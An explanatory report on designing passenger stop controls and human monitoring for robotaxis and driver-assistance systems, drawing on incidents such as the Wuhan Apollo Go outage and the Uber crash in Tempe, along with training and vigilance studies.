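Tesla promises on its website that riders will always be able to request that the car pull over or stop. A request leaves the timing to the vehicle. This is reasonable because the vehicle has rear-facing sensors and the passenger probably hasn't looked behind. But in a silent failure, the software that chooses when and where to stop may itself be faulty.

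Mike Johns ran into a mild version of this problem on his way to the airport in Arizona, when his Waymo started circling a parking lot. NBC DFW dates the event to 9 December 2024, though many accounts put it in January 2025, when the story spread. Bacon, in *Waymo passenger nearly misses his flight after car drives in circles*, reports that Johns counted eight loops.

Waymo contacted Johns before he contacted anyone, because it had received an alert about a possible routing problem. The employee on the line told him she couldn't control the car and asked him to use the app. She then tried to make the car pull over, while the screens showed that it was "temporarily pausing" the ride and "finding a spot". Waymo told the Los Angeles Times that the delay lasted about five minutes and that the car then took Johns to his destination (*Los Angeles man is trapped in circling Waymo on way to airport*,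 2025).

Johns noticed the fault without an explanation and had plenty of time to act, but he had no control that worked without the car navigating correctly. The car could have stopped where it was in the parking lot, though doing so on a motorway would have been dangerous. A designer can therefore have the car stop in place when someone presses the emergency control at very low speed and away from traffic, and pull over elsewhere.

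The vehicle should sometimes delay an emergency stop, for example when it is on a level crossing or in a tunnel with a fire behind it. On many trains, the driver can override a passenger's emergency brake for the same reason until the train reaches a better place to stop. A robotaxi has no driver to make that decision, so the designer has to limit how long the software can delay the stop.

One possible design has two stages. Pressing the emergency button once makes the vehicle announce where it will pull over and begin to do so. If it doesn't begin within, say, 5 s, or if the passenger presses again, a separate brake controller slows it gently in its lane with the hazard lights on. The controller should check only that the vehicle has started the manoeuvre, because reaching a safe place on a motorway can take a minute. It would also need rules for places where stopping is dangerous, such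 as level crossings.

Passengers could also have a button that only makes the car drive more cautiously, like one of the two in Avgousti's experiment. A mistaken press would slow the car for just a few seconds, so the button would be worth pressing even on a weak suspicion. Avgousti argues that needless presses are a bigger worry than system failures in a fully autonomous car, which by definition handles every situation itself. No such car exists yet, so designers of real robotaxis have to plan for both.

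### Stopped in the wrong place

A car can reach its minimal risk condition in a dangerous place. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in Wuhan, China, according to AP (2026). Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Passengers could open the doors, but some were too frightened to get out.

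*Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers* describes a passenger surnamed Lu, who told City News Service that his calls from the in-car screen were repeatedly cut off. He eventually reached customer service on a public hotline and waited nearly an hour for help that didn't come. Then he called the police, who got him off the road almost two hours after the car had stopped.

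Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that nobody was injured, but 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary written a hundred days later, reports several rear-end collisions. The commentary attributes the outage to a lost connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that stopped the cars where they were. This explanation is plausible but unofficial, since the police had announced only a system failure.

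Stopping in the lane may be the least bad choice for a car that can no longer steer or detect its surroundings, but a car that has only lost its connection may still be able to drive to the side of the road. If 600 vehicles an hour use the lane, a robotaxi that blocks it for two hours forces 1,200 drivers to avoid a collision.

Tesla's plan for first responders describes a better response to lost connectivity, in which the Model Y turns on rapidly flashing hazard lights and tries to pull over at the nearest safe place. Waymo tells riders that its cars will pull over or, if necessary, stop in the road. These are the intended responses, but they can fail. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left many Waymo cars stalled in traffic.

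Remote support also fails when many vehicles need it at once. If 100 passengers call at the same time and ten agents spend 6 minutes on each call, the last callers wait 54 minutes. An operator that staffs its support team for ordinary days therefore can't count a call button as a safety control during a fleet-wide failure, when passengers may need it most.

The displays in Wuhan had some value before the cars stopped. A passenger surnamed Zhou recalled that hers repeatedly warned of a problem and advised her not to open the door. The car drove on and then stopped on an elevated road. If it could still pull over when the warnings appeared, it would have been more useful to offer to end the ride before the ramp. It would have been better still for the car to stay off the elevated road without asking her.

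Apollo Go resumed service in parts of three districts of Wuhan about four months later, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

### Tesla's safety monitors and remote drivers

Tesla puts employees called safety monitors in some of its robotaxis, but accounts differ about where they sit. Press reports placed them in the front passenger seat when the service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, Tesla's crash narratives to NHTSA describe at least two later crashes with a monitor behind the wheel and no passengers on board. Both can be true if Tesla seats monitors differently on different trips. By April 2026, Tesla's plan for first responders described a Model Y with nobody in the driver's seat whenever the car is in autonomous mode.

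A monitor who sits behind the wheel is a test driver. If the same employee sits in the passenger seat, they have the same duty but can't reach the pedals, like the Las Vegas attendant whose controller was locked away. You can't tell from the job title which controls the person had, so anyone using these crashes as evidence about human supervision first has to find out where the monitor sat.

In both crashes that Engadget describes, a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, a remote operator took over after a monitor asked for help, then sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. In January 2026, a remote operator drove into a temporary barricade at about 9 mph. A person behind the wheel could in principle have braked. But a monitor who has just asked for help may assume that the remote operator has the situation under control, and at 9 mph the car covers 4 m every second.

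At most robotaxi companies, remote staff advise the driving software rather than steer the vehicle. Navya could technically drive its Las Vegas shuttle from a control centre in Lyon, but didn't because the network delay would have made this unsafe. If a company does allow remote driving, the person in the car needs a brake that overrides the remote operator and a clear instruction that they may use it at any time.

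### Where to put the button and how to guard it

Riders can use a physical button by feel, and it stays in one place. An on-screen button can carry a clear label in the rider's language, but a movie or menu can hide it, and the screen can fail. Tesla's *Get Support With Robotaxi* advises tapping "Pull Over" on the screen or in the app if the car is still moving after a collision. Yet Tesla warns first responders that the Model Y's touchscreen may not work after a serious event. The Cybercab's overhead button is a sensible backup if it doesn't depend on the same power supply and computer as the screen.

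A button's label should match what the button does. "Stop" is a poor name for a button that makes the car pull over, because a passenger who presses it may expect the car to brake immediately and then panic when it keeps moving. MOIA, Volkswagen's ride-sharing company, puts two buttons above each seat, according to its *In urgent cases, you can reach the fleet control center*. The one with a phone icon is for questions, and the red one marked SOS/Stop is for emergencies.

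Designers can prevent accidental presses with a flip-up cover, a recessed button or a button that must be held down. At 50 km/h, a car travels 14 m during a one-second hold, a delay that matters little when the car has taken a wrong route but a great deal when a pedestrian is in its path. A shallow recess would stop most elbows and bags from pressing the button without adding much delay. The Cybercab's lever distinguishes an ordinary exit from an emergency by how hard the passenger pulls. Frightened people tend to pull hard, so this guard is weakest when a passenger is confused about whether the car has stopped.

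Some people press emergency controls as a prank. MOIA warns that repeated unnecessary use of the support button can get a rider excluded from its trial, and Tesla warns that ending a trip improperly could cause a fatal accident. These warnings probably deter pranksters, but they may also deter someone who suspects a fault but isn't sure. Zoox asks riders to be observant and to call about any unexpected vehicle behaviour, which is more useful if a company wants people to report faults.

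A passenger can also be safer if the car keeps moving. The Los Angeles Times mentions pedestrians who have blocked robotaxis and harassed the people inside. A stop request should therefore not automatically unlock the doors in traffic, and people outside the car should not be able to trigger a stop. The passenger still needs a manual way out in case of fire or a power failure.

An overhead button may be out of reach for someone with limited arm movement, and a touchscreen is hard to use without sight. The Cybercab's lever requires a firm upward pull. In a Zoox, the emergency door handles are in two diagonally opposite corners, and the passenger has to pull the handle while pushing the door. A second stop button on the armrest, with a raised symbol, would help many of these people. An app that works with a screen reader could help others, if they have the phone in hand.

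A support call excludes people who can't hear or speak unless it also works in text. Waymo's *Accessibility features* include on-screen text of spoken trip updates and a message when Support needs to call. At Zoox, riders can text the support team, but staff confirm a pull-over request through the vehicle's speakers, so a deaf rider might not know the car is waiting for an answer. Waymo's wheelchair-accessible vehicles have human drivers, so stop controls for riders seated in wheelchairs are largely untested there.

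### What to show after the press

When a passenger presses the stop button, the vehicle should acknowledge it at once with a sound, a light and a message. Otherwise the passenger can't tell a delayed stop from a broken button, and may press again or reach for the door.

The acknowledgement should then become a live explanation of the stop, for example "Stopping on the right after the junction, about 150 m. Stay belted." This gives the passenger something to check, unlike "Finding a safe place to stop". If the car has to delay the stop, the message should give the reason, such as "Level crossing ahead. Stopping after it."

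Once the car has stopped, the passenger needs to know whether to stay inside. Waymo asks riders to keep their seat belts on and leave the driving controls alone after an unexpected stop. That advice suits a stop on a motorway but not a car on fire, so a fixed message is not enough. The vehicle can report which side has passing traffic, and a person with a camera view, if available, can give better advice. According to Zoox's plan for first responders (2025), remote staff who can see the situation trigger the vehicle's recorded announcements.

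The car shouldn't display promises that the operator can't keep. A passenger in Wuhan read on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. A passenger who believes such a message may stay in a dangerous position instead of calling the police. The car could display the emergency number from the start, and show a countdown only once a specific staff member has accepted the job.

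### Rules on stop controls

The most direct rule is the European Union's type-approval regulation for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which requires a way for people on board to request a minimal risk manoeuvre that stops the vehicle. If the design includes a remote operator, the people on board must also be able to call that operator. As adopted in 2022, the regulation lets passengers request a stop but doesn't give them direct control of the brakes, so a pull-over button could satisfy it.

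The UN's lane-keeping rule, Regulation 157, is written for cars with a driver who can take over with the wheel and pedals, so it doesn't specify what controls a passenger in a driverless vehicle should have. Its braking limit is still a useful benchmark. A car that stops itself because the driver hasn't responded should normally slow at no more than 4 m/s². The UN has been preparing a broader regulation for automated driving systems, including those without a driver, and a developer should check its final text before settling the design.

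In the United States, the NTSB noted in 2019 that the federal vehicle standards did not explicitly address automated driving. Nevada's permit form asked the shuttle's operator to affirm that the vehicle could alert a human to take over or, if nobody on board could do so, reach a minimal risk condition. Neither the standards nor the form set a rule for passenger stop buttons. In 2025, NHTSA announced changes to standards for vehicles without manual controls, but the changes it listed concerned gear selection, windscreens and lighting. American companies therefore seem to have had considerable freedom to decide what happens when a passenger presses a stop button, though state permits and individual exemptions can add conditions.

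According to 数智研究社, a draft of a mandatory Chinese national standard completed in June 2026 requires the vehicle to use its own systems to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance. A designer could apply the same principle to the passenger's button by making sure it works when the vehicle has no signal.

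## Preparing passengers and untrained drivers to monitor

A stop button is only useful to someone who can tell that the car is doing something wrong and knows what the button does. Test drivers learn both at work, but passengers and supervising owners usually have to figure them out on their own. Short training seems to improve people's knowledge more than their behavior.

### What non-experts lack

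A mental model is a person's idea of how a system works and where it fails. *Do I have it?* (Mohammad, Kim and colleagues) reports that many drivers have a poor mental model of their car's automation and misjudge what it can do. The owner's manual may not help much. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the manuals of 12 carmakers and found that they gave limited guidance on when the systems might not work. The manuals also used different names for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, including Dynamic Radar Cruise Control, Smart Cruise Control and Distronic Plus.

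Most owners don't get lessons either. In a J.D. Power survey reported in Ford Authority's *Consumers fail to find value in driver assistance systems* (2025), 43% of respondents had taught themselves to use driver assistance features, and 30% had learned from a dealer. Owners can learn what a button does by trial and error, but they learn little about rare faults that way, because months can pass without one. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers' Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022), new owners' knowledge of adaptive cruise control improved only somewhat in six months.

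Passengers also don't know how the car normally drives, so on a first ride they can't tell its normal behavior from a fault. A test driver who has spent weeks in the same model knows how close it gets to parked cars and where it starts to brake for a junction. Regular riders get used to the car, but they may also come to accept a fault as normal, such as rolling over the same stop line every morning for a month.

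Finally, few passengers have ever used the emergency control, so their first attempt is likely to be in a real emergency.

### How two people read the same message

Suppose the display shows "Object ahead, slowing" at 50 km/h. The table compares how a test driver and a first-time passenger might respond.

| What happens next | Test driver | First-time passenger |
|---|---|---|
| The car slows, and there is a box in the lane | Notes that the software may have detected the box without identifying it | Feels reassured, or wonders what the object is |
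| The car keeps its speed | Knows it should be braking by now and presses the pedal | May assume it will brake later |
| The car brakes on an empty road | Suspects a false detection, checks the mirror and overrides the braking | May assume the car has detected something they can't see |
| A person is about to step into the road | Treats "object" as possibly a person and covers the brake | May look for a thing and overlook the person |

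A car that brakes comfortably slows by about 11 km/h every second, so a test driver can tell almost at once whether the explanation "slowing" is true. A passenger who reads the same explanation has nothing to compare it with.

*Explainability in Automated Driving* (Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) argues that a novice may need a fuller explanation of the car's action where an experienced driver needs only a brief cue. The paper bases this on theories of how people learn and has yet to test it on passengers. It also creates a practical problem, because novices need the longest messages but have the least time to use them. Replacing "object" with "person crossing" in the message helps a little, but the rest of the explanation has to come earlier, before the car moves off or during a quiet part of the ride.

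Even a simple display can be hard to understand when it doesn't show something on the road. Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation*, showed 80 people videos of driving with the dashboard display of a 2017 Mercedes. Nearly everyone understood when the cruise control had detected a car ahead, according to NOLN's *IIHS Report*. But when a car ahead was still out of range, most participants struggled to understand what was happening, whether or not they had been trained. A cyclist the system missed would also be absent from the display, and passengers would have to notice this without any training.

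### Ford's studies of confused drivers

Carmakers have seen similar confusion in their own tests. Ford studied drivers in 2018 and 2019 while developing BlueCruise, its hands-free Level 2 system, and submitted the studies to NHTSA. The Wall Street Journal reviewed unredacted copies, and To Vima published its account as *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*.

In a 2018 study, more than 40 people drove a Cadillac with General Motors' Super Cruise on a Michigan highway. One in four wrongly believed that if the automatic steering failed and the car left its lane, Super Cruise would bring it back. Four in five missed the first warning to take the wheel, a flashing green light, though they noticed later warnings.

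In 2019, Ford tested its unfinished system on a highway in California. More than half the drivers failed to press the correct button for adaptive cruise control, and 60% believed the system would return the car to its lane if it strayed. When Ford simulated an event that required them to take over, 10% did not respond to the first prompts.

The false belief about steering is the most troubling result for live explanations. If a display correctly shows the car's path drifting over the lane marking, a driver who thinks the system will fix this can understand the display perfectly and still not touch the wheel.

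Ford told the Journal that it had improved the dashboard graphics and messages before launching BlueCruise in 2021. It said that nearly all participants in its pre-launch tests understood the critical parts of the system after one drive, and that it had since seen no sign of confusion in its research or customer feedback. Ford also said that a camera that tracks the driver's eyes adds protection, and that attentive drivers are safer with the system than without it. General Motors replied that the 2018 results do not reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with the technology.

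Both replies are partly fair, since the studies tested newcomers on early versions. But the figure for understanding comes from Ford itself, and a driver who can explain their role after a test drive may still fail to act a year later. Ford also pointed to the more than half a billion miles that people had driven with BlueCruise. *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles* (Dnistran) reports that the total has since passed one billion. Mileage doesn't measure whether drivers understand the system, and the NTSB has found that overreliance on automation contributed to two fatal BlueCruise crashes.

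### What short training changes

People can learn a surprising amount from reading briefly about a system. Zhang, Guo and colleagues trained 36 middle-aged and older people who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. Twelve read ordinary owner's manuals, twelve studied a clear illustrated summary on a tablet, and twelve practised eight difficult situations, such as a lane closed by cones, in a driving simulator. Everyone took a quiz before the training, right after it and about a week later.

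The table shows estimated scores for the people who read the manuals. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the improvement since the first quiz divided by the typical spread of scores. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

| Questions | Before | Right after | About a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false | 64% | 92% (d = 1.43) | 89% (d = 1.28) |
| Multiple choice | 17% | 66% (d = 1.51) | 63% (d = 1.42) |

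The tablet group improved by another 18 percentage points on the multiple-choice questions right after training, but its advantage was no longer significant a week later. The simulator, the most expensive method, did no better than the manuals, and it produced a smaller immediate gain on the true-or-false questions.

The high scores a week later may overstate how much participants would have remembered without a refresher. They took the last quiz straight after driving a car with both systems for about 37 minutes, with an experimenter on hand to answer questions. It was also their third time taking the quiz.

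The researchers also counted how often people switched the systems on. The tablet group did so about 1.4 times as often as the manual group. The researchers interpret this as safer use, but it may only show that the tablet group felt more confident. They did not measure whether these drivers would notice a malfunction.

Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding*, came closer to measuring that. They trained 60 people and then had them drive a simulator through some situations where the assistance was reliable and some where it was not. Every group learned something. People who got feedback on their answers during training raised their score on adaptive cruise control from 62% to 91%, while those with only the basic lesson went from 70% to 82%. Yet in the simulator, every group made the right decision between 68% and 72% of the time.

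A second experiment with another 60 people compared videos to lessons in a real car. The car lessons taught people more, but again their decisions were not clearly better. Neither experiment included an untrained group, so training may still be better than none.

Practising failures looks more promising. *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity* (AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 2023) reports a simulator study in which drivers who met more of the situations that a system handles badly understood it as well after one session as the regular group did after four. This result is still about understanding, but it fits with work by Beggiato and colleagues, cited by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, which found that drivers tended to forget the limits of adaptive cruise control that they had never experienced. An owner who reads once that the car may not detect a stationary vehicle, and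 then drives for a year without meeting one, may forget this limit before they need to know it.

Training can also do harm. *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System* reports that lessons can make people overconfident when they stress what a system can do and play down its limits, even if every statement is accurate. Most of the differences between the groups remained after people had driven the car. A carmaker's sales demonstration could therefore make someone a worse monitor than no lesson would.

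Owners will not benefit from training unless they take it. Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems*, offered people training on a 107-mile drive without telling them to use it. More than 80% of those offered short interactive lessons during the drive completed most or all of them. The researchers did not test whether the lessons worked. They also chose a quiet route and safe places for each lesson to begin, which would be hard to arrange for every owner.

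### What a non-expert can reasonably catch

These gaps in knowledge limit what an untrained person can monitor. Someone who doesn't know how the system fails can only compare its driving with rules they already know. They also take longer to decide because they don't know what is normal, so an error has to last long enough for them to recognize it and act. The message has to use ordinary words, and the control has to be simple enough to use for the first time under stress. False alarms have to be rare, or people will ignore the alerts or stop the car needlessly. The person also has to be awake and know that they are allowed to act.

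The first of these conditions has the best evidence. In the first experiment by Zhang, Kim and Brennan, drivers did very well when the problem was obvious from ordinary driving and badly when they had to remember a technical limit.

| Situation | Right decision | Drivers who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic ahead | Turn off adaptive cruise control | 98% |
| Speed limit drops from 55 to 40 mph | Slow down | 92% |
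| Clear lane markings | Leave lane keeping on | 78% |
| Sharp bend on a rural road | Turn off adaptive cruise control and slow down | 73% |
| Moderate bend on a highway | Leave the combined speed and steering system on | 58% |
| Faded lane markings | Turn off lane keeping | 48% |
| Dark tunnel | Turn off adaptive cruise control | 43% |

All these drivers had just learned about the system's limits, but fewer than half remembered or applied the one about tunnels. They had to turn off a system because it might fail, and a failure in progress could be easier to notice. Still, the result suggests that passengers should watch for faults they can judge without technical knowledge, such as the car driving through a red light or past a "road closed" sign.

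The error also has to last much longer than takeover studies suggest. The drivers who made the right decision took 10.5 s on average, usually counting from when they could see the problem. They were not in an emergency, so they could probably have been quicker. But if a passenger took that long at 50 km/h and then pressed a button that braked the car at 2 m/s², the first sign of the fault would have to appear about 194 m before the hazard. That is realistic for a closed road or a wrong turn, but not for a pedestrian at a crossing.

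The wording of messages and the design of controls are easier to improve. Most drivers in Ford's 2018 study missed the flashing green light, perhaps because green usually means that everything is fine. Drivers wouldn't have to interpret a message like "Take the wheel" in this way. In 2019, drivers had trouble with the cruise-control button, which suggests that even licensed drivers, with no emergency to distract them, can't be relied on to pick one unfamiliar button from several. A passenger should need only one button, and it should do the same thing in every vehicle the operator runs.

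### Too many needless stops

After training that taught them to look for the system's limits, 22% of drivers in the table above made the wrong decision on a road with clear markings, and 42% did so on the moderate bend. They presumably turned off a system that could handle the road. Teaching people to be suspicious can make them intervene more often without making them better at judging when they need to.

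The problem is worse for passengers because dangerous faults should be rare. Suppose passengers take a million rides, during which the cars make ten dangerous errors that unfold slowly enough for someone to intervene. Passengers catch two of them, but on one ride in a thousand somebody presses the button needlessly, which makes 1,000 needless presses. If one needless stop in 500 causes a crash, those presses cause two crashes, as many as the passengers prevent.

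The figures are invented, but an operator can use them to see where to improve the balance. Telling passengers not to press unless they are certain would reduce the needless presses and probably the useful ones too. Operators would do better to make each needless press less dangerous, for example by having the car slow gently and pull over. They can also explain the car's harmless oddities before the ride, such as creeping forward at blind junctions, so that passengers are less likely to press the button because of them.

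### Passengers who fall asleep

Some passengers can't monitor the vehicle because they fall asleep. The Los Angeles Times article *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* reports that emergency services recorded 99 calls about sleeping riders in Waymo's first nine months in Austin, about one every three days. Austin officials said that San Francisco had 250 such incidents in 2025.

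The calls usually start with a remote assistant, who tries to wake the rider through the car's speakers and must call 911 if that fails. If the assistant can't tell whether the rider is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack. Only about 3% of the calls end with a hospital trip. One rider in Los Angeles, Ditto Kasendar, woke to find firefighters opening the door nearly an hour after his six-minute ride had ended.

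These figures can't be used to calculate what share of passengers sleep without the number of rides. The share who needed an emergency call is probably tiny, but the count leaves out riders who doze off and wake when the assistant speaks or the car stops, as well as those absorbed in a film. A voice that can't wake a rider in a parked car is unlikely to make them a useful monitor in the few seconds before a crash. Takeover studies found that people with their eyes closed took an extra 1.19 s, but someone who is deeply asleep or drunk would surely need far longer.

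Passengers who sleep are doing nothing wrong, since being able to sleep on the way home is one reason to take a robotaxi. An operator that needed its riders awake would have to offer a service without that benefit.

Owners who supervise an automated vehicle have a duty to monitor it, and some misunderstand that duty. In a survey by IIHS, a US road safety institute funded by insurers, 6% of people thought it would be acceptable to nap while using Tesla's Autopilot, and 3% thought so of other systems, NOLN reports. Others may understand the duty and ignore it. Fortune's *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren't actually safer* (2026) quotes Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who said it was obvious that people were buying the technology to help them drive home drunk. Training won't stop people from ignoring this duty, and even sober, well-trained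 owners lose vigilance on long drives.

For passengers who are awake, an operator can at least make the expectations clear. A spoken briefing before the first ride could take 15 seconds:

"You don't need to watch the road. If the car does something that looks dangerous, press the red button, and it will pull over. You won't be charged for a mistake. Try the button now."

The practice press works only if the car is parked and in a practice mode, so that it doesn't call the support team. It lets the passenger try once before an emergency and see how the car responds. The briefing leaves out how sensors work because a passenger can't use that information. An owner's training should be longer, with simulated failures, immediate feedback and a refresher every few months, because people forget the limits they never encounter.

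### Who is to blame when nobody intervenes

Untrained people may not help when asked, but Atakishiyev and colleagues value the people on board as an extra check. They describe "reactive" explanations, which invite a passenger to respond to an emergency, for example by taking control when nobody outside the vehicle can. Removing the button because most passengers will never use it well would be a mistake, since a passenger is already there and may notice something that every sensor has missed.

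The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the opposing worry the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. Koopman has similarly argued that if a company designs an automated vehicle that needs people to do something they predictably can't, it shouldn't be able to blame them when they fail.

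Live explanations could make this worse. Suppose a car misreads a sign, displays "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" and crashes. The car's log records that the message was on the screen for six seconds and that the passenger had a stop button. A lawyer could use this record to argue that the passenger knew about the danger and chose to do nothing, even though the passenger may have been reading a book.

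Disputes like this already arise when owners supervise their own vehicles. In 2021, Barry Wooten died in Georgia when his Ford pickup left the road at an exit ramp. His family is suing Ford, claiming that the truck's assistance system plotted a path off the road and that he had no time to take control. Ford told regulators that the system had performed as designed. Both accounts could be true, because a Level 2 system is designed to rely on the driver to correct its mistakes. By that standard, a fatal steering error can count as the driver's failure even if no driver could have reacted in time.

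But drivers are sometimes at fault. Another Ford pickup crashed and overturned near Toledo, Ohio, and the driver, Seetaram Palepu, was ticketed for failing to control it and later paid a fine on a reduced charge. He blamed a cruise-control malfunction, and his wife, a Ford engineer, reported that the system wouldn't turn off. According to Ford, the truck's data showed that the assistance had been off for at least 20 seconds and that Palepu had pressed the accelerator all the way down. If Ford is right, he may have pressed the wrong pedal. Independent investigators should be able to check such data, because the manufacturer has an interest in what it shows.

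Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, says in the article on sleeping riders (Bloomberg, republished by the Los Angeles Times) that companies have less reason to solve a problem when somebody else takes responsibility for it. He was talking about cities that send firefighters to wake robotaxi riders, but the point applies equally to relying on passengers to monitor. A developer that can count on riders to catch wrong speed limits has less reason to pay for a better map.

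### Counting a passenger in the safety case

The dispute matters in practice when a developer writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. If passengers are an extra check, the developer might claim that they reduce the risk from some malfunctions. Suppose 30% of passengers are paying attention when a car heads into a closed road, 80% of those recognise the error, and 70% of those who recognise it press the button in time. Passengers would then stop about 17% of such errors. The developer would need evidence for each figure from ordinary riders who weren't expecting a fault, and would have to subtract the harm caused by needless stops from the benefit.

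Elish's and Koopman's arguments imply that the developer should claim no safety benefit from passengers' monitoring. For robotaxis this is clearly the better rule, and not only because it is fairer. A robotaxi drives empty on its way to pick up riders, so it already has to be safe enough with nobody inside. If it needed an alert passenger to keep the risk acceptable, it would be too risky on every empty trip and on every trip with a sleeping passenger.

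The design should still account for passengers even though the calculation excludes them. The safety case should cover the button as a possible source of harm, including what happens when a child or a drunk rider presses it. Operators should investigate every press, because a passenger who wrongly stops one car may have noticed a real fault that matters elsewhere. The terms of service should state that riders have no duty to monitor and won't be blamed for failing to intervene.

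A developer can't leave out the supervising owner in the same way, because a Level 2 car isn't safe without one. The developer has to show in the safety case that ordinary owners, with the training they actually get, can catch the system's errors in time. Results from engineers or test drivers aren't enough evidence of that, and neither are quiz scores. If one owner in ten misses the first prompt to take over, as in Ford's 2019 test, the developer also has to show how the car will protect that owner.

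## Keeping a backup driver attentive

Backup drivers learn in training what to look for, but they also have to keep watching during the hours when the car does nothing wrong. A test driver may repeat the same loop dozens of times before the software makes a dangerous mistake, and an owner supervising their own car may drive for months before it makes one. Experiments and crash investigations suggest that many people stop watching well before then, and that some who are watching still react too late.

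### Why watching a reliable system is hard

People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth measured it in the 1940s, when radar operators were missing targets late in their watches. He asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial in small steps and report the occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half hour.

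*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, argues that designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, but leave people the parts they can't automate, which include watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are bad at watching, and they get worse at taking over because they no longer practise. The machine also tends to fail in the hardest cases, so the person taking over needs more skill than before.

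Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants, where an operator may have minutes to diagnose a fault, whereas a driver often has seconds. But any licensed driver can recognise a stopped car, while a plant operator may have to work out what is wrong from dozens of dials.

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton tested whether the same decline occurs in automated driving in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018). Participants watched the road for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, they detected fewer hazards and took longer to respond. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful. To measure a detection rate in 40 minutes, the researchers must have presented hazards far more often than dangerous faults occur in a real car. Real monitoring is therefore probably harder, although real drivers also have more reason to pay attention because they could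 crash.

Drivers can watch the road and still crash when automation fails. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues put 106 drivers in highly reliable automated cars on a test track. After about 30 minutes, the automation failed, in some cases by not avoiding a car or a bag in the lane. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the car or bag.

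Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers expected the car to deal with the object. A live explanation of the car's plan, such as "No braking planned", might help by contradicting that expectation. But the experiments didn't test such a message, and nothing would trigger one if the software hadn't detected the object.

Feng (2026) notes in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* that looking at the road, understanding what is happening there, deciding to step in, and being ready to drive develop at different rates. A driver who has lost situation awareness therefore can't recover it just by looking up. They may be looking at the road within half a second and still not know which of the cars ahead has stopped.

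### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 mph with one test driver on board. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and camera footage.

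The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, and with it the evidence that she was walking towards the car's lane.

Uber's car had no live display of the software's output, so the last column of the table is an inference about what one would have shown.

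| Time before impact | What the software registered | What a live display would probably have shown |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | A vehicle outside the car's path | A vehicle to the left |
| 5.2 s | An unknown, stationary object | "Unknown object" to the left |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | By turns a vehicle and an unknown object, outside the car's path | A label that kept changing |
| 2.6 s | A bicycle, soon predicted to stay in the next lane | A cyclist in the next lane |
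| 1.5 s | An unknown object partly in the car's lane | A path that steered around the object |
| 1.2 s | A bicycle in the car's path, and an emergency | A cyclist directly ahead |

At that point, the car did not brake, because Uber had programmed it to wait one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the test driver took over. The company worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. The car gave no alert when this second began. When the second ended, 0.2 s before impact, the software calculated that its maximum permitted braking couldn't prevent the crash. It was designed not to brake hard just to soften a collision, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The test driver turned the wheel 0.02 s before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

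If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as it detected the emergency, it would have hit her at roughly 18 mph, or at about 27 mph if the brakes had taken 0.3 s to respond.

Records show that the test driver's account was streaming a television show from 9:16 p.m., about three minutes before the car reached a public road. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of her time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her last glance down began 6 s before impact and lasted 5 s.

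The backup driver told investigators that she had been using the tablet mounted on the dashboard. The tablet's log shows no interaction at that time, and the tablet displayed only the route and the car's progress along it while the car was moving.

An attentive driver would probably have had enough time to stop. Four days after the crash, under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, although he was going 5 mph and knew what to look for. On the night of the crash, Herzberg was about 350 feet away when the software detected her. Hard braking then had to start within about 4 s, so someone who needed 2.5 s to respond could have looked away for up to 1.5 s and still stopped.

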